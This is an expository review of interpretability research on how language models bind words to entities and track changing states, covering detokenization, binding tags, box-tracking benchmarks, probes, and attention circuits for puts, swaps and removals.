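Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama2-7B joins the pieces of English words in two steps at layer 1. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, passing it from piece to piece if necessary. The layer's feed-forward part, which handles each token separately, then combines this information with the last piece's own vector. Dai and colleagues saw the order direction most clearly at layer 8 of the same model, so the model has normally joined the pieces well before that layer.

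But *From Tokens to Words* also reports that 23% of multi-token words never become decodable from their last piece. The model may still recognise some of these words in a form that the decoding method misses. If it doesn't recognise a name, a tag or an order index should still work, because neither depends on the word. A lexical lookup needs the word's identity, so the model might confuse "Siobhan" with another name that ends in "han".

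Busigin and Pinter's probe could help test this. It uses early layers to predict whether the joining succeeded, and scores between 0.94 and 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. A researcher could use it to sort names into joined and unjoined groups, then run the same binding swap on both.

The closest test of the lexical prediction is Enouen and Galhotra's experiment with four-word keys. When keys shared words, accuracy fell most in the model that relied least on position. But the experiment measured only accuracy, and the keys shared whole words rather than pieces of words.

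### Attributes longer than one token

Two of the experiments by Feng and Steinhardt involve longer words or phrases. In one, the multiple-choice task, the tokenizer splits "Negative" so that the last piece is "ative". The binding information was at "ative" and the space after it, as the detokenization results would suggest. But the model doesn't seem to use tags in this task, so the experiment can't show where a tag would be.

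The other experiment gives each person a one-sentence biography, from which the model has to infer an occupation. The answers changed as the tag view predicts when Feng and Steinhardt replaced a name's state, but not when they replaced a biography's state. They attribute this failure to their method, which replaced the state of only the first token in the biography.

The success with names is more informative because it counts against the simpler account, in which the model stores "Ann" with her biography. The same loophole applies here as in the capitals task, though.

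The biographies also did worst in the transfer test, which erases the tags in a capitals text with three pairs and adds difference vectors from another task. The mean log probability of the right answer gives a fuller picture than accuracy alone:

| Source of the added vectors | Length of attributes | Accuracy | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | one token | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| Names before countries | one token | 0.87 | −1.07 |
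| People and foods | one token | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| Coloured shapes | one token | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| Biographies | about a sentence | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| Nothing added | – | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random directions | – | 0.31 | −2.15 |

Compared with adding nothing, the biography vectors restore 29% of the accuracy and 26% of the log probability that the capitals task's own vectors restore. The shape vectors restore 71% of the accuracy and 80% of the log probability. The biography vectors therefore work poorly, but they do help. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, and the sampling error is around 0.03 with 100 texts and three questions each, so 0.47 is well above chance.

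There are at least three possible explanations for the low score:

- **A different mechanism.** The model may connect people to long descriptions in some other way, so these vectors contain little of what the capitals task uses.
- **A poor estimate.** The tags may be the same, but biographies vary more than country names, so an average over 500 samples contains more noise. It also contains any other regular difference between the first and second biographies, such as how far into the text they begin.
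- **The wrong token.** The tag may be mainly on the last word of the biography or the full stop, while the researchers measured at the beginning, as in the failed swap.

If the problem was the wrong token, it must have arisen when the vectors were measured, because Feng and Steinhardt added them to capitals texts, in which every name and country is a single token.

The failed swap makes the third explanation plausible, but that explanation is incomplete if the vectors did come from the first token. Restoring only the names' tags would leave all three countries with the same tag, so the model would have no basis for choosing between them. A score above chance suggests that the biography vectors also carry some binding information on the attribute side. This is possible even at the first token of the second biography, because that token comes after "About Omar:".

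To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure a difference vector at each token of the biography and add each one in turn to the capitals texts. They could also repeat the estimate with 5,000 samples, which would reduce the noise by a factor of about three, or add the capitals vectors, which are known to work, to the biographies.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Vectors from a later token restore accuracy | Wrong token |
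| Accuracy rises with the number of samples | Poor estimate |
| Neither helps, and the capitals vectors have no effect on biographies at any token or at all tokens together | Different mechanism |

Country names of one, two and three tokens in the same sentence frame would test the effect of length alone better than biographies, which also make the task harder and put the names further apart.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar word

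Studies use "unfamiliar", "novel" and "held-out" for quite different things:

| What is new | Example | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The word is new to the model | an invented object called a "pothlard" | Binding depends on what the model has learned about the word |
| The word is new to the probe | a well-known country missing from the probe's word list | The researcher's method doesn't extend to other words |
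| The pairing contradicts expectation | eggs in the wardrobe and coats in the fridge | General knowledge overrides the text |

The second kind is not evidence about the model's own abilities. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes cover a fixed list of countries, so they can't detect that someone lives in a country outside that list, even if the model has bound the person to the country correctly. The failure of the grid probes in new domains may be a similar limitation of the method.

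### Invented and improbable objects in stories

Drożdż and Heilbron tested invented and improbable objects in short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Lila puts a bookmark into the bag, then moves it to the drawer. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one container to four objects in four containers. They read more naturally than box texts, but they also come from templates, with just 6 names, 12 ordinary objects and 4 containers.

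The study has two tasks. In the explicit task, a person or model has to name the object's final container. In the implicit task, people choose between two answers, while for models the researchers compare the probabilities of two continuations, in which the character later takes the object out of the right container or a wrong one.

The 48 human participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For each task, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one.

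| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| People, all stories | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| People, easiest stories | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| People, hardest stories they saw | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | – | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | – | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, base model | – | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, instruction-tuned | 93.5% | – |

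Pythia reached human level on the implicit task at 410 million parameters. Pythia models did no better than chance on the explicit task, which Drożdż and Heilbron expected because these models were not trained to answer questions. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect on both tasks at every level.

Earlier work with the box dataset suggested that tracking requires much larger models. Kim and Schuster found that models trained only on text failed at the task even with 175 billion parameters. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal later found robust tracking at 13 billion parameters after training on 500 billion additional tokens of code, or at 7 billion parameters after 2 trillion. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that these requirements come from the artificial, program-like box task rather than from tracking itself.

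They are probably right that the requirement depends on the task, but the tasks differ in more than natural wording. Their questions are about where an object is, whereas the box questions are about what a box contains. In the printed stories, the last clause that moves the queried object also names its final container, so a model can answer from that clause alone. The contents of a box can depend on several operations. Small models may therefore have passed a test that requires less tracking.

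In at least three of the printed examples of the implicit task, the wrong continuation names a container that has not appeared in the story. A model that favors words already in the story would get these right without tracking where anything is. The comparison with humans is also unequal, because people read under a time limit while a model can attend to every earlier word as it answers.

To test unfamiliar words, the researchers replaced the ordinary objects with 12 pseudowords, such as "rint" for "ring" and "pothlard" for "postcard". They also used 12 improbable objects, including a squid, a volcano and justice. They gave these versions only to the models.

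Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of accuracy on the ordinary stories in every model family and both tasks. The models did detect the change, since they assigned the pseudoword stories probabilities 10¹⁷ to 10²⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones. Stories with improbable objects were 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ times less probable than the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that models can find an object's container without prior information about the object. Unfamiliar words could still make the task slightly harder, because a 3-point difference is within the range of chance variation even with 550 trials per version. The result doesn't favour one mechanism over another, because tags and order indices don't depend on the word, and a lexical lookup would also work if the model can match a repeated string.

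The unfamiliar words also appear only as objects, and the answers are always familiar containers, so a model never has to produce a word like "pothlard". Answering "What is in the box?" would require it to find the invented word and reproduce all its tokens in order.

The improbable objects are a weak test of the third kind of unfamiliarity. A volcano is as out of place in a bag as in a drawer, so general knowledge doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. Models can do badly when general knowledge does favour a wrong answer, as Tulu-2-13b did on texts whose nurses and CEOs went against gender stereotypes. A story that puts the eggs in the wardrobe and the coats in the fridge would test this with objects.

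### Whether varied training makes binding independent of the word

Pretrained models are trained on a very wide range of text, which may be why they can handle words like "rint". Li and Webb tested how training variety affects their small networks, mainly on a task other than binding. The network is given three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new words, and has to add a third that follows the same pattern.

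To check whether a network represents the rule independently of the words, the researchers replaced its average internal state for one rule with that for the other. The flip rate is the share of answers that change to what the other rule would give:

| What varied in training | Least variety | Most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | close to 100% with 500 or more |
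| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words tied to one role | near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

Accuracy on ordinary test sequences can hide these differences. When each word appeared only as A or only as B in training, the networks still scored close to 100% on new sequences that kept those roles. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a large vocabulary did well.

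Variety isn't strictly necessary, because networks with 50 or 100 words eventually reached high flip rates if training continued long after they had learned to answer correctly. They seem to have started with a shortcut based on word statistics and replaced it later.

The binding task showed a similar dependence on vocabulary and role. Li and Webb estimated the tag vectors from half of the entity words and tested them on the other half, which they describe as novel. The network had probably seen those words in training, since with 5 million training sequences and a vocabulary of 20,000, each word would appear about 1,000 times on average. So the test shows that a tag vector works on words not used to estimate it, but it doesn't show that the network can bind a word it has never seen, unless the researchers also kept those words out of training.

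The binding flip rate dropped when every training word was tied to one role, and this result is more relevant to unfamiliar words. The study's general method is to measure flip rates in such experiments on sequences with reversed roles. If this was also done for binding, the low rate was measured on words in roles they had never filled in training.

Binding templates also use different words for different roles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, define a separate set of words for each role, so their tests never use the same word in two roles. In a text such as "Georgia lives in Chad. Chad lives in Jordan.", "Chad" has both roles, and a lexical lookup of it could lead to either clause. The separate sets can't have created a shortcut like the one in the small networks, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues' models learned from broad text before being tested on templates.

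### A new word that is only one token long

Very few tests of a binding mechanism use names split into several tokens or invented words, and perhaps none was designed for that purpose. The story experiments measured only answers, and the biographies were one extra task in a study of single-token words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in a chemistry task as in their other tasks, but its words, such as "acetone" and "crucible", are ordinary ones familiar to a large model.

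If a model fails on a pseudoword such as "pothlard", the cause could be either the word's novelty or its length, because the tokenizer has to build it from pieces the model already knows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) provides a way to separate the two by creating artificial words from newly sampled embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter a model.

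In Llama 3.2, the artificial words were about as far from the average of a set of real words (1.114) as the real words themselves were (1.111). But their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) to the nearest word in the vocabulary was 0.226, compared with 0.684 for the real words. Each artificial word is therefore new to the model but takes up a single token.

The study used these words to investigate how models choose between "a" and "an". In a binding experiment, one could take the place of "coffee", with a question about which box it is in. Four kinds of word would then separate length from novelty:

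| | Known to the model | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One token | coffee | artificial embedding |
| Several tokens | a known word that the tokenizer splits | pothlard |

If the usual swap failed only for words with several tokens, the likely cause would be their length, perhaps because the researcher had replaced the wrong piece. If it failed only for artificial words, the mechanism would depend on what the model has learned about a word. The artificial word would have to be the one in the question, because the model has no token for it that it could output as the answer.

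## Whether models update a state or collect the facts when asked

Nearly all the mechanisms described so far come from texts whose facts stay true to the end. When the text goes on to change them, the model has to take the later sentences into account. This example, in the format that Tang and colleagues use, contains one put, one remove and one move:

> The coffee is in Box 0, the stone is in Box 1, the map and the coat are in Box 2, the string is in Box 3, the watch is in Box 4, the meat is in Box 5, the pen is in Box 6. Put the rock into Box 1. Remove the coat from Box 2. Move the coffee in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

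| | Start | After the put | After the remove | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0 | coffee | coffee | coffee | nothing |
| Box 1 | stone | stone, rock | stone, rock | stone, rock, coffee |
| Box 2 | map, coat | map, coat | map | map |
| Box 3 | string | string | string | string |
| Box 4 | watch | watch | watch | watch |
| Box 5 | meat | meat | meat | meat |
| Box 6 | pen | pen | pen | pen |

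A model could build this table one column at a time as it reads, revising its record at every operation. On this updating view, it has the contents of all seven boxes before the question comes. On the collecting view, the model looks back for the sentences that mention Box 1 once the question names that box, and assembles the answer from them without ever building the table.

Since a transformer can't revise the vectors of earlier tokens, an updated record would have to be in the vectors of later tokens, such as the full stop after the last operation. The two views differ on what those vectors contain before the question is asked.

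### Which changes require the earlier state

A model can solve the example without updating a state, because each operation names its object and the last sentence that mentions an object is enough to place it. The last sentence about the coffee puts it in Box 1, and the last one about the coat removes it.

"Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1" is harder because it names no object, so the model has to determine what was in Box 0 at that point. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* uses only this kind of move in its advanced version of the box task. It also leaves half the boxes empty so that each object moves more often.

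*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such changes into four levels, using assignments in a computer program. Each level has a rough equivalent with boxes:

| Level | In a program | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x = 4, never changed | The coffee is in Box 0. |
| Assignment by value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Move the coffee to Box 1. |
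| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | Lock Box 0 if it is open, and open it if it is locked. |
| Reference to other variables | swap x and y | Swap the contents of Boxes 0 and 1. |

Finding the latest mention is enough for the first two levels but not for the other two. Moving a box's whole contents belongs to the hardest level, because three such moves can swap the contents of two boxes using an empty third box. The box texts in Tang and colleagues' mechanism study are at the second level.

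### Models trained to update

Transformers can learn to compute a changing state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, 100 of them would take about 100 layers, and this Pythia model has 12. But rearrangements can be combined before they are applied. Swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two turns A B C into B C A, which is the same as moving the first object to the end. A model can therefore group a sequence as

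a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

and combine neighbouring groups in each layer. The groups double in length each time, so seven layers are enough for 128 rearrangements.

To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then, at one layer, restored the original vectors for every token up to a chosen point. If information about the first rearrangement has already moved past that point, restoring the vectors does not recover the original answer. The number of tokens they had to restore to recover it grew roughly exponentially with depth, as the doubling predicts. Probes for the current order also succeeded on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers.

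Some models added a shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then worked out the rest by doubling. Pythia models already trained on text tended to learn plain doubling, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, and the order of the training data could decide which mechanism a model learned. Plain doubling generalised better to longer sequences, but accuracy with either mechanism dropped steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the training length.

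Li and colleagues found no evidence that even these models simulate the changes step by step. The intermediate vectors hold combined changes rather than a series of states.

The training also required the models to give the current order after every rearrangement, which rewarded having it ready at every token. Ordinary text rewards this much less, because after "Remove the coat from Box 2." a model only has to predict the next word. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language.

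In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a model with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end with a query for the value of z. Finding the value can take up to four steps. After training, the model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

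When the researchers replaced vectors with those from a program with a different starting number, they could follow the number from line to line through layers 6 to 9, on the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain. These tokens come before the question, so their vectors can't depend on which variable it is about. The model must therefore have started to resolve "q = b" without information about whether the answer would be needed, which fits the updating view.

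However, the researchers' probes suggest that the model tracks only what it needs to follow the chains, not the complete state of the program. Following a chain of references is also a different problem from replacing an outdated value.

The model reached this solution in three phases. At first it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised accuracy to 56%. It learned to follow chains only in the third phase. The finished model still used the first-line shortcut and overrode it when the answer was elsewhere, so one network can contain both a shortcut and a general method for the same question.

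### How accurately models track changes

GPT-3.5 could track changes to some extent, while the similar GPT-3 seemed unable to. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on program code explained the difference. They and Toshniwal tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing models with and without additional training.

LLaMA-7B, the model with the static circuit of 72 heads, was right 98% of the time when no operation had affected the box and 4% of the time when at least one had. FLoat-7B, a version of it trained further on arithmetic, scored 89% and 6%. On the changed boxes, neither model did better than a baseline that randomly chooses up to three of the objects mentioned together with the box, so the static circuit evidently isn't enough for tracking changes.

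Additional training on code made the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model more accurate on boxes whose contents had changed, but it helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Gemma little. Additional training on mathematics did not consistently help. The highest accuracy on changed boxes was 64.9%, from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama model that was also trained to follow instructions.

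The comparison can't fully separate the effect of code from that of more training, because the study includes no model trained on as much additional ordinary text.

Prompting matters too. Tang and colleagues measured how often a model gave exactly the right set of objects, with and without two worked examples in the prompt:

| Operations on the queried box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
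| CodeLlama-13B, no examples | 5% | 23% | 5% | 12% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 29% | 56% | 27% | 43% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two examples | 91% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 69% | 67% | 57% |

Many of CodeLlama's errors were on empty boxes, where it failed to answer "nothing". On non-empty boxes, its accuracy after one operation was still only 13%.

### With and without written-out reasoning

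A model that writes out its reasoning can record the state in its own text and read it back, whether or not its vectors hold that state. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Earlier models could do the task at first but often failed after a certain number of steps.

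*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The model manages four files, each locked or unlocked, and must not move or delete a locked one. Background jobs occasionally report that they have toggled a file's lock, without giving its new value. This is a third-level change because the new value depends on the old one.

| Share of attempts that targeted a locked file | No reasoning | With reasoning |
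|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

Part of this gap comes from difficulty acting on a known state, not just from losing track of the locks. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of the files, the table helped the models less than the reasoning had. Filler of the same length as the reasoning also helped less.

Another test covered written records that go out of date. In 75 cases, an earlier reply had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its earlier replies were still in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With both the replies and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. The outdated replies made this error more common, and fresh reasoning often failed to prevent it.

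Newer models still have trouble with the harder levels. The four-level hierarchy's benchmark includes sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on fixed values and assignment by value, but on self-reference and swaps they fell to chance by the time the texts reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Two open models with 7 billion parameters got about 90% right on assignment by value but were at chance on swaps at every length. These are the best scores from six ways of writing the same problem, which varied a lot in difficulty. A problem written as changes to spreadsheet cells was much harder than the same problem written in the style of an existing long-context test.

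So models do best on changes they could handle by finding the latest mention. This fits the collecting view but doesn't prove it, because a model that updates its state in a limited number of layers would also have more trouble with long sequences of swaps.

### What the last token contains

Tang and colleagues tested the two views by probing the vector at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with most results from CodeLlama. For each of the 100 objects in the dataset they trained three probes:

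- A global probe says which of the seven boxes the object is in, or that it is in none. In the opening example, the probe for "map" should answer Box 2 even though the question is about Box 1.
- A local probe says whether the object is in the queried box. The probes for "stone", "rock" and "coffee" should say yes, and the rest no.
- A mention probe says only whether the text has mentioned the object.

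Because most of the 100 objects don't appear in a given text, the main scores cover only those that do. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the vector contains some information about the whole text, but the global probes couldn't recover which object was in which box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

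The 0.9 is only slightly above the 87% that a probe would score by always predicting "no". The opening text mentions nine objects, and eight of them are in some box at the end, so "no" is the right answer for 55 of the 63 combinations of object and box.

Tang and colleagues trained the probes in a way that counteracts this imbalance, and in an appendix they report two measures that the imbalance can't inflate. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box (recall), and 57% of the objects they named were there (precision). Random guesses among 100 objects would have a precision of about 1%. The vector therefore does represent the contents of the queried box, though less clearly than a score of 0.9 suggests.

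A second test examined whether a model waits for the question and then goes through the changes in order, in successive layers. It would first represent Box 1 as containing the stone, then the stone and the rock, and finally all three objects. If so, probes for the earlier states should work best in earlier layers.

The probes could read the earlier states in about the same layers as the final one, but less accurately, as you would expect if the probes were picking up the objects that the states have in common. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B, and both analyses included only texts that the model had answered correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question appears, rather than tracking states incrementally.

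### What a failed probe can exclude

The low global score is good evidence against a complete table that a linear probe can read at the last token, but much weaker evidence against updating in general.

The model produces its answer about Box 1 at the last token, where the contents of Box 5 are irrelevant. A record of all the boxes could instead be spread over the tokens of the operations, with each part available if a question requires it. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by training local probes at the box numbers in the operation sentences. The probes had 29% recall and 13% precision in CodeLlama, and 51% recall and 15% precision in Llama-3.1-70B.

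But they ran this test only on vectors from the last layer, because the probes at the final "the" had worked best around the final layers. Later tokens can't read these vectors, since attention in each layer uses the vectors that enter that layer. A record that later tokens could use would have to be in an earlier layer, and this test would miss it if the information had faded by the last one.

The record could also have a form that a linear probe doesn't detect. In the models trained on rearrangements, for example, the intermediate vectors represent combined changes. A probe for the state of the objects would fail on such a vector, even though the model had already done part of the updating.

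For the same reason, the test of earlier states contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it may seem. It rules out a step-by-step simulation at the last token, which they did not find either. It could not detect a model that combined changes by doubling, because such a model would not pass through the earlier states in order.

The probe results are also limited because Tang and colleagues trained the probes on texts without worked examples, where the models did badly. Llama-3.1-70B got 29% right after one operation without examples and 91% with two examples. The global probes are worth repeating with examples, since a model that updates its state would be more likely to do so where it tracks changes well.

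### How a put works

The mechanism for adding objects gives some support to the view that models collect the facts when asked. Tang and colleagues used texts in which the queried box holds one object from the opening description and another added by a later "put" operation. They traced the attention heads behind each answer, much as Prakash and colleagues had done in LLaMA-7B. In CodeLlama, they found 106 heads for the described object and 118 for the added one, in the same four groups as the static circuit.

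The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in the two late groups, which carry the object's place in the list to the last token and then fetch the object, but hardly any in the two early groups. To compare what the groups do, the researchers took one circuit, replaced one group with its counterpart from the other circuit, and set all remaining heads to their average outputs. The replacement worked best for the earliest group, which binds the object to its box. So different heads seem to do the same job in the two kinds of sentence.

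The two circuits also pass on information in the same form. The researchers found the subspace of the last token's vector that carries the place of the described object. Swapping only that subspace between texts redirected the model's answer for the added object just as well, and the subspace found for the added object also worked for the described one. In Gemma-2-2B the subspaces were just as similar, though the two circuits differed more in one of the early groups.

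The model can therefore use "Put the rock into Box 1" much like one more clause in the list, without revising anything. But the circuits explain only the first object the model names. CodeLlama's first word was a correct object in 91% of these texts, but it gave the complete contents in only about 19%. It usually listed either the described objects or the added ones, and rarely both. Gemma-2-2B started correctly in 62% of cases and gave the full contents in 1%. I think these errors are evidence that the models collect the facts when asked, because a model that read from an updated entry for the box should list both objects.

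### Whether naming the objects explains the difference

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from the trained ones because the box texts name the objects in every operation. A model that can find the relevant words later may have little need to represent the changes as it reads. This explanation fits the point about latest mentions, and it predicts that models update their state more when an operation doesn't name its objects.

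*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested how four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters handle swaps. In the prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items of two boxes, then a question about what one of them contains.

If the sock starts in Box S and the text then swaps R and S, an updating model would store the sock with Box R. Oh and Demberg found signs that the model instead keeps the original pairs and redirects the question from R to S. When they exchanged vectors between texts, the object's influence on the answer came directly from its first mention, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full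 model and 0.34 for random sets of heads.

They also replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with the one from a text with a different arrangement. If the model stored an updated table at that token, this should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only the box that the question had originally been about. Replacing the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box.

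The second result gives little evidence about when the model worked out the swap, because a vector so close to the output would have a strong effect whether the model updates a state or collects the facts when asked. The first result is more informative, but it covers only one token. The other words in the swap sentence kept their original vectors, which could have preserved the original answer.

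This is still evidence that naming isn't the whole explanation, since the swap names no object and the models apparently didn't update. The evidence is limited because one swap requires only one redirection. Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap, but a long series of swaps that all affect the queried box would be harder. The model would have to follow one redirection after another or, like the models trained on rearrangements, combine the swaps first.

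The training task seems to me at least as likely an explanation as the naming. Li and colleagues' models had to report the state after every change, while a model trained on ordinary text often never has to report it. Tang and colleagues mention a related possibility, that current models tend to compute only what the goal requires and so don't track every box before they know the question. Putting the question before the description would help test this. If the models then kept the contents of the queried box up to date from sentence to sentence, not knowing the question would be a better explanation than an inability to update.

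## How removal works and why the original dataset hid its failures

A model that collects the facts when asked can treat "Put the rock into Box 1" as one more clause to look up. "Remove the coat from Box 2" is harder, because the clause that places the coat in Box 2 is still in the text and the model has to keep the coat out of its answer. Tang and colleagues studied how models do this, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, and concluded that the model suppresses the removed object in every box, not only the one named in the sentence.

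### Tracing a word the model leaves out

The methods used to find the put circuit trace a word that the model produces. After a removal, the correct answer leaves a word out, and a model can leave out "coat" for many reasons, including failing to locate it in the first place. The usual swap is also hard to set up, because a second text in which the coat is removed from a different box would describe something impossible.

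The prompt adds another restriction because it ends with "Box 2 contains the". The word "nothing" can't follow that phrase, so Box 2 has to keep at least one object.

CodeLlama is only moderately good at the task. With one removal, its first word was a correct object in about 84% of texts, but it gave the full contents of a non-empty box in only 32%. It often listed the original contents, including the removed object, or added objects from neighbouring boxes.

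### The removed object's score

Tang and colleagues compared each text with a copy that lacked the removal sentence, and measured how the sentence changed the score of the removed object. They used 500 pairs of each of these kinds:

| | Start | Removal | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the queried box | apple and cake in Box 0 | apple from Box 0 | Box 0 |
| Removal from another box | apple and cake in Box 1 | apple from Box 1 | Box 0 |

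The removal sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text. The logit for "apple" rose least when the apple was removed from the queried box. Its average change was then about zero, so "apple" fell in the ranking because the logits of other objects rose. For example, if "apple" stays at 6.0 while "cake" rises from 5.8 to 6.8, "cake" now ranks higher.

The apple's score also fell when it was removed from the other box, though by less. This drop doesn't help answer the question, because the apple was never in Box 0. It suggests that the model lowers a removed object's score whichever box it leaves.

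Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models the researchers tested showed the same order of effects, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Training on code doesn't seem to be the cause. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers class as models without code training, though it was not clear in Llama-2-7B.

"Every box" is a simplification, though, because the larger drop for the queried box means that the box number has some influence. Distance matters too. In CodeLlama, objects removed from boxes near the queried one dropped more than objects removed from distant boxes, which resembles the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. With two worked examples, this distance effect largely disappeared in CodeLlama, but not in Gemma-2-9B.

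The suppression was also about as strong when CodeLlama's first word was wrong as when it was right, so its ordinary mistakes on removal texts probably have another cause.

### A probe with three answers

To find where the signal comes from, Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 700 possible pairs of a box and an object (7 boxes and 100 objects). Each probe classifies its pair as absent, present or removed, using the vector at either the object or the box number in a sentence. The main score counts only the pair that the sentence is about, such as the coat and Box 2.

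Accuracy was high at both the object and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10, and higher at the box number. Most errors at the object came from moves. At "coffee" in "Move the coffee in Box 0 to Box 1", neither box number has appeared yet, so the vector can't show whether a given box is losing the coffee or gaining it. A third of the operations are moves, and a guess on a move is right half the time, so accuracy at the object is limited to about 5/6, or 83%, which is about what Llama-3.1-70B reached.

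A high probe score at the object doesn't show that the vector there contains the object-box pair. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the watch is new and the box number comes later, so the vector at "watch" can't contain Box 1. Yet the object probes were almost perfect once the researchers excluded moves. For the pair in the sentence, the right label is always "present" or "removed", and a probe could choose between them using a vector that recorded only whether the object follows "Remove the".

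### Erasing the signal

Tang and colleagues then erased what the probe reads and checked whether the answer changed. In its simplest form, if the rows of W are the probe's weight vectors, the edit to a vector h is

h* = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh

The edit sets Wh* to zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish the three states. It leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For each operation, the researchers used 100 texts that the model had answered correctly. For a removal, the edit counts as a full success if the model names the removed object again and still names the others in the box.

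| Where the signal is erased | After a removal | After a put |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The removed object returns (early layers) | Partial success |
| Box number | No effect on the removed object | The added object disappears (a few early layers) |

Tang and colleagues call the signal on the object word the remove tag. The more accurate signal at the box number seems to have no effect on whether the model names the removed object. Erasing it in several layers at once had no effect, and neither did pushing the vector from "removed" towards "present". The same kind of edit at the box number works for a put, so the method can be effective there. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-70B.

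This is a clear example of information that a researcher can decode but the model doesn't appear to use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that used amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information a probe has found and measure the effect. That work found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters for the task.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping the vectors of certain tokens in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well, but swapping the vectors had no effect. If Tang and colleagues had used only probes, they would probably have located the removal mechanism at the box number.

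They did not find how the tag on the object reaches the answer. They copied a whole removal sentence from a second text to test whether the sentence passes on a place in the list, but the answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

### Why the tag ignores the box

In "Remove the coat from Box 2", the box number comes after "coat", so the vector at "coat" can't depend on it. That vector could include the coat's earlier location, which the model can look up in the description, but a tag at "coat" is the same whether the sentence ends in "Box 2" or "Box 5".

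Tang and colleagues call this global removal, as opposed to local removal, which affects only the named box. In the original dataset, the two almost always give the same answer because of three rules:

- Each object occurs only once.
- An object can leave only the box that contains it.
- A put always introduces an object that the text has not mentioned.

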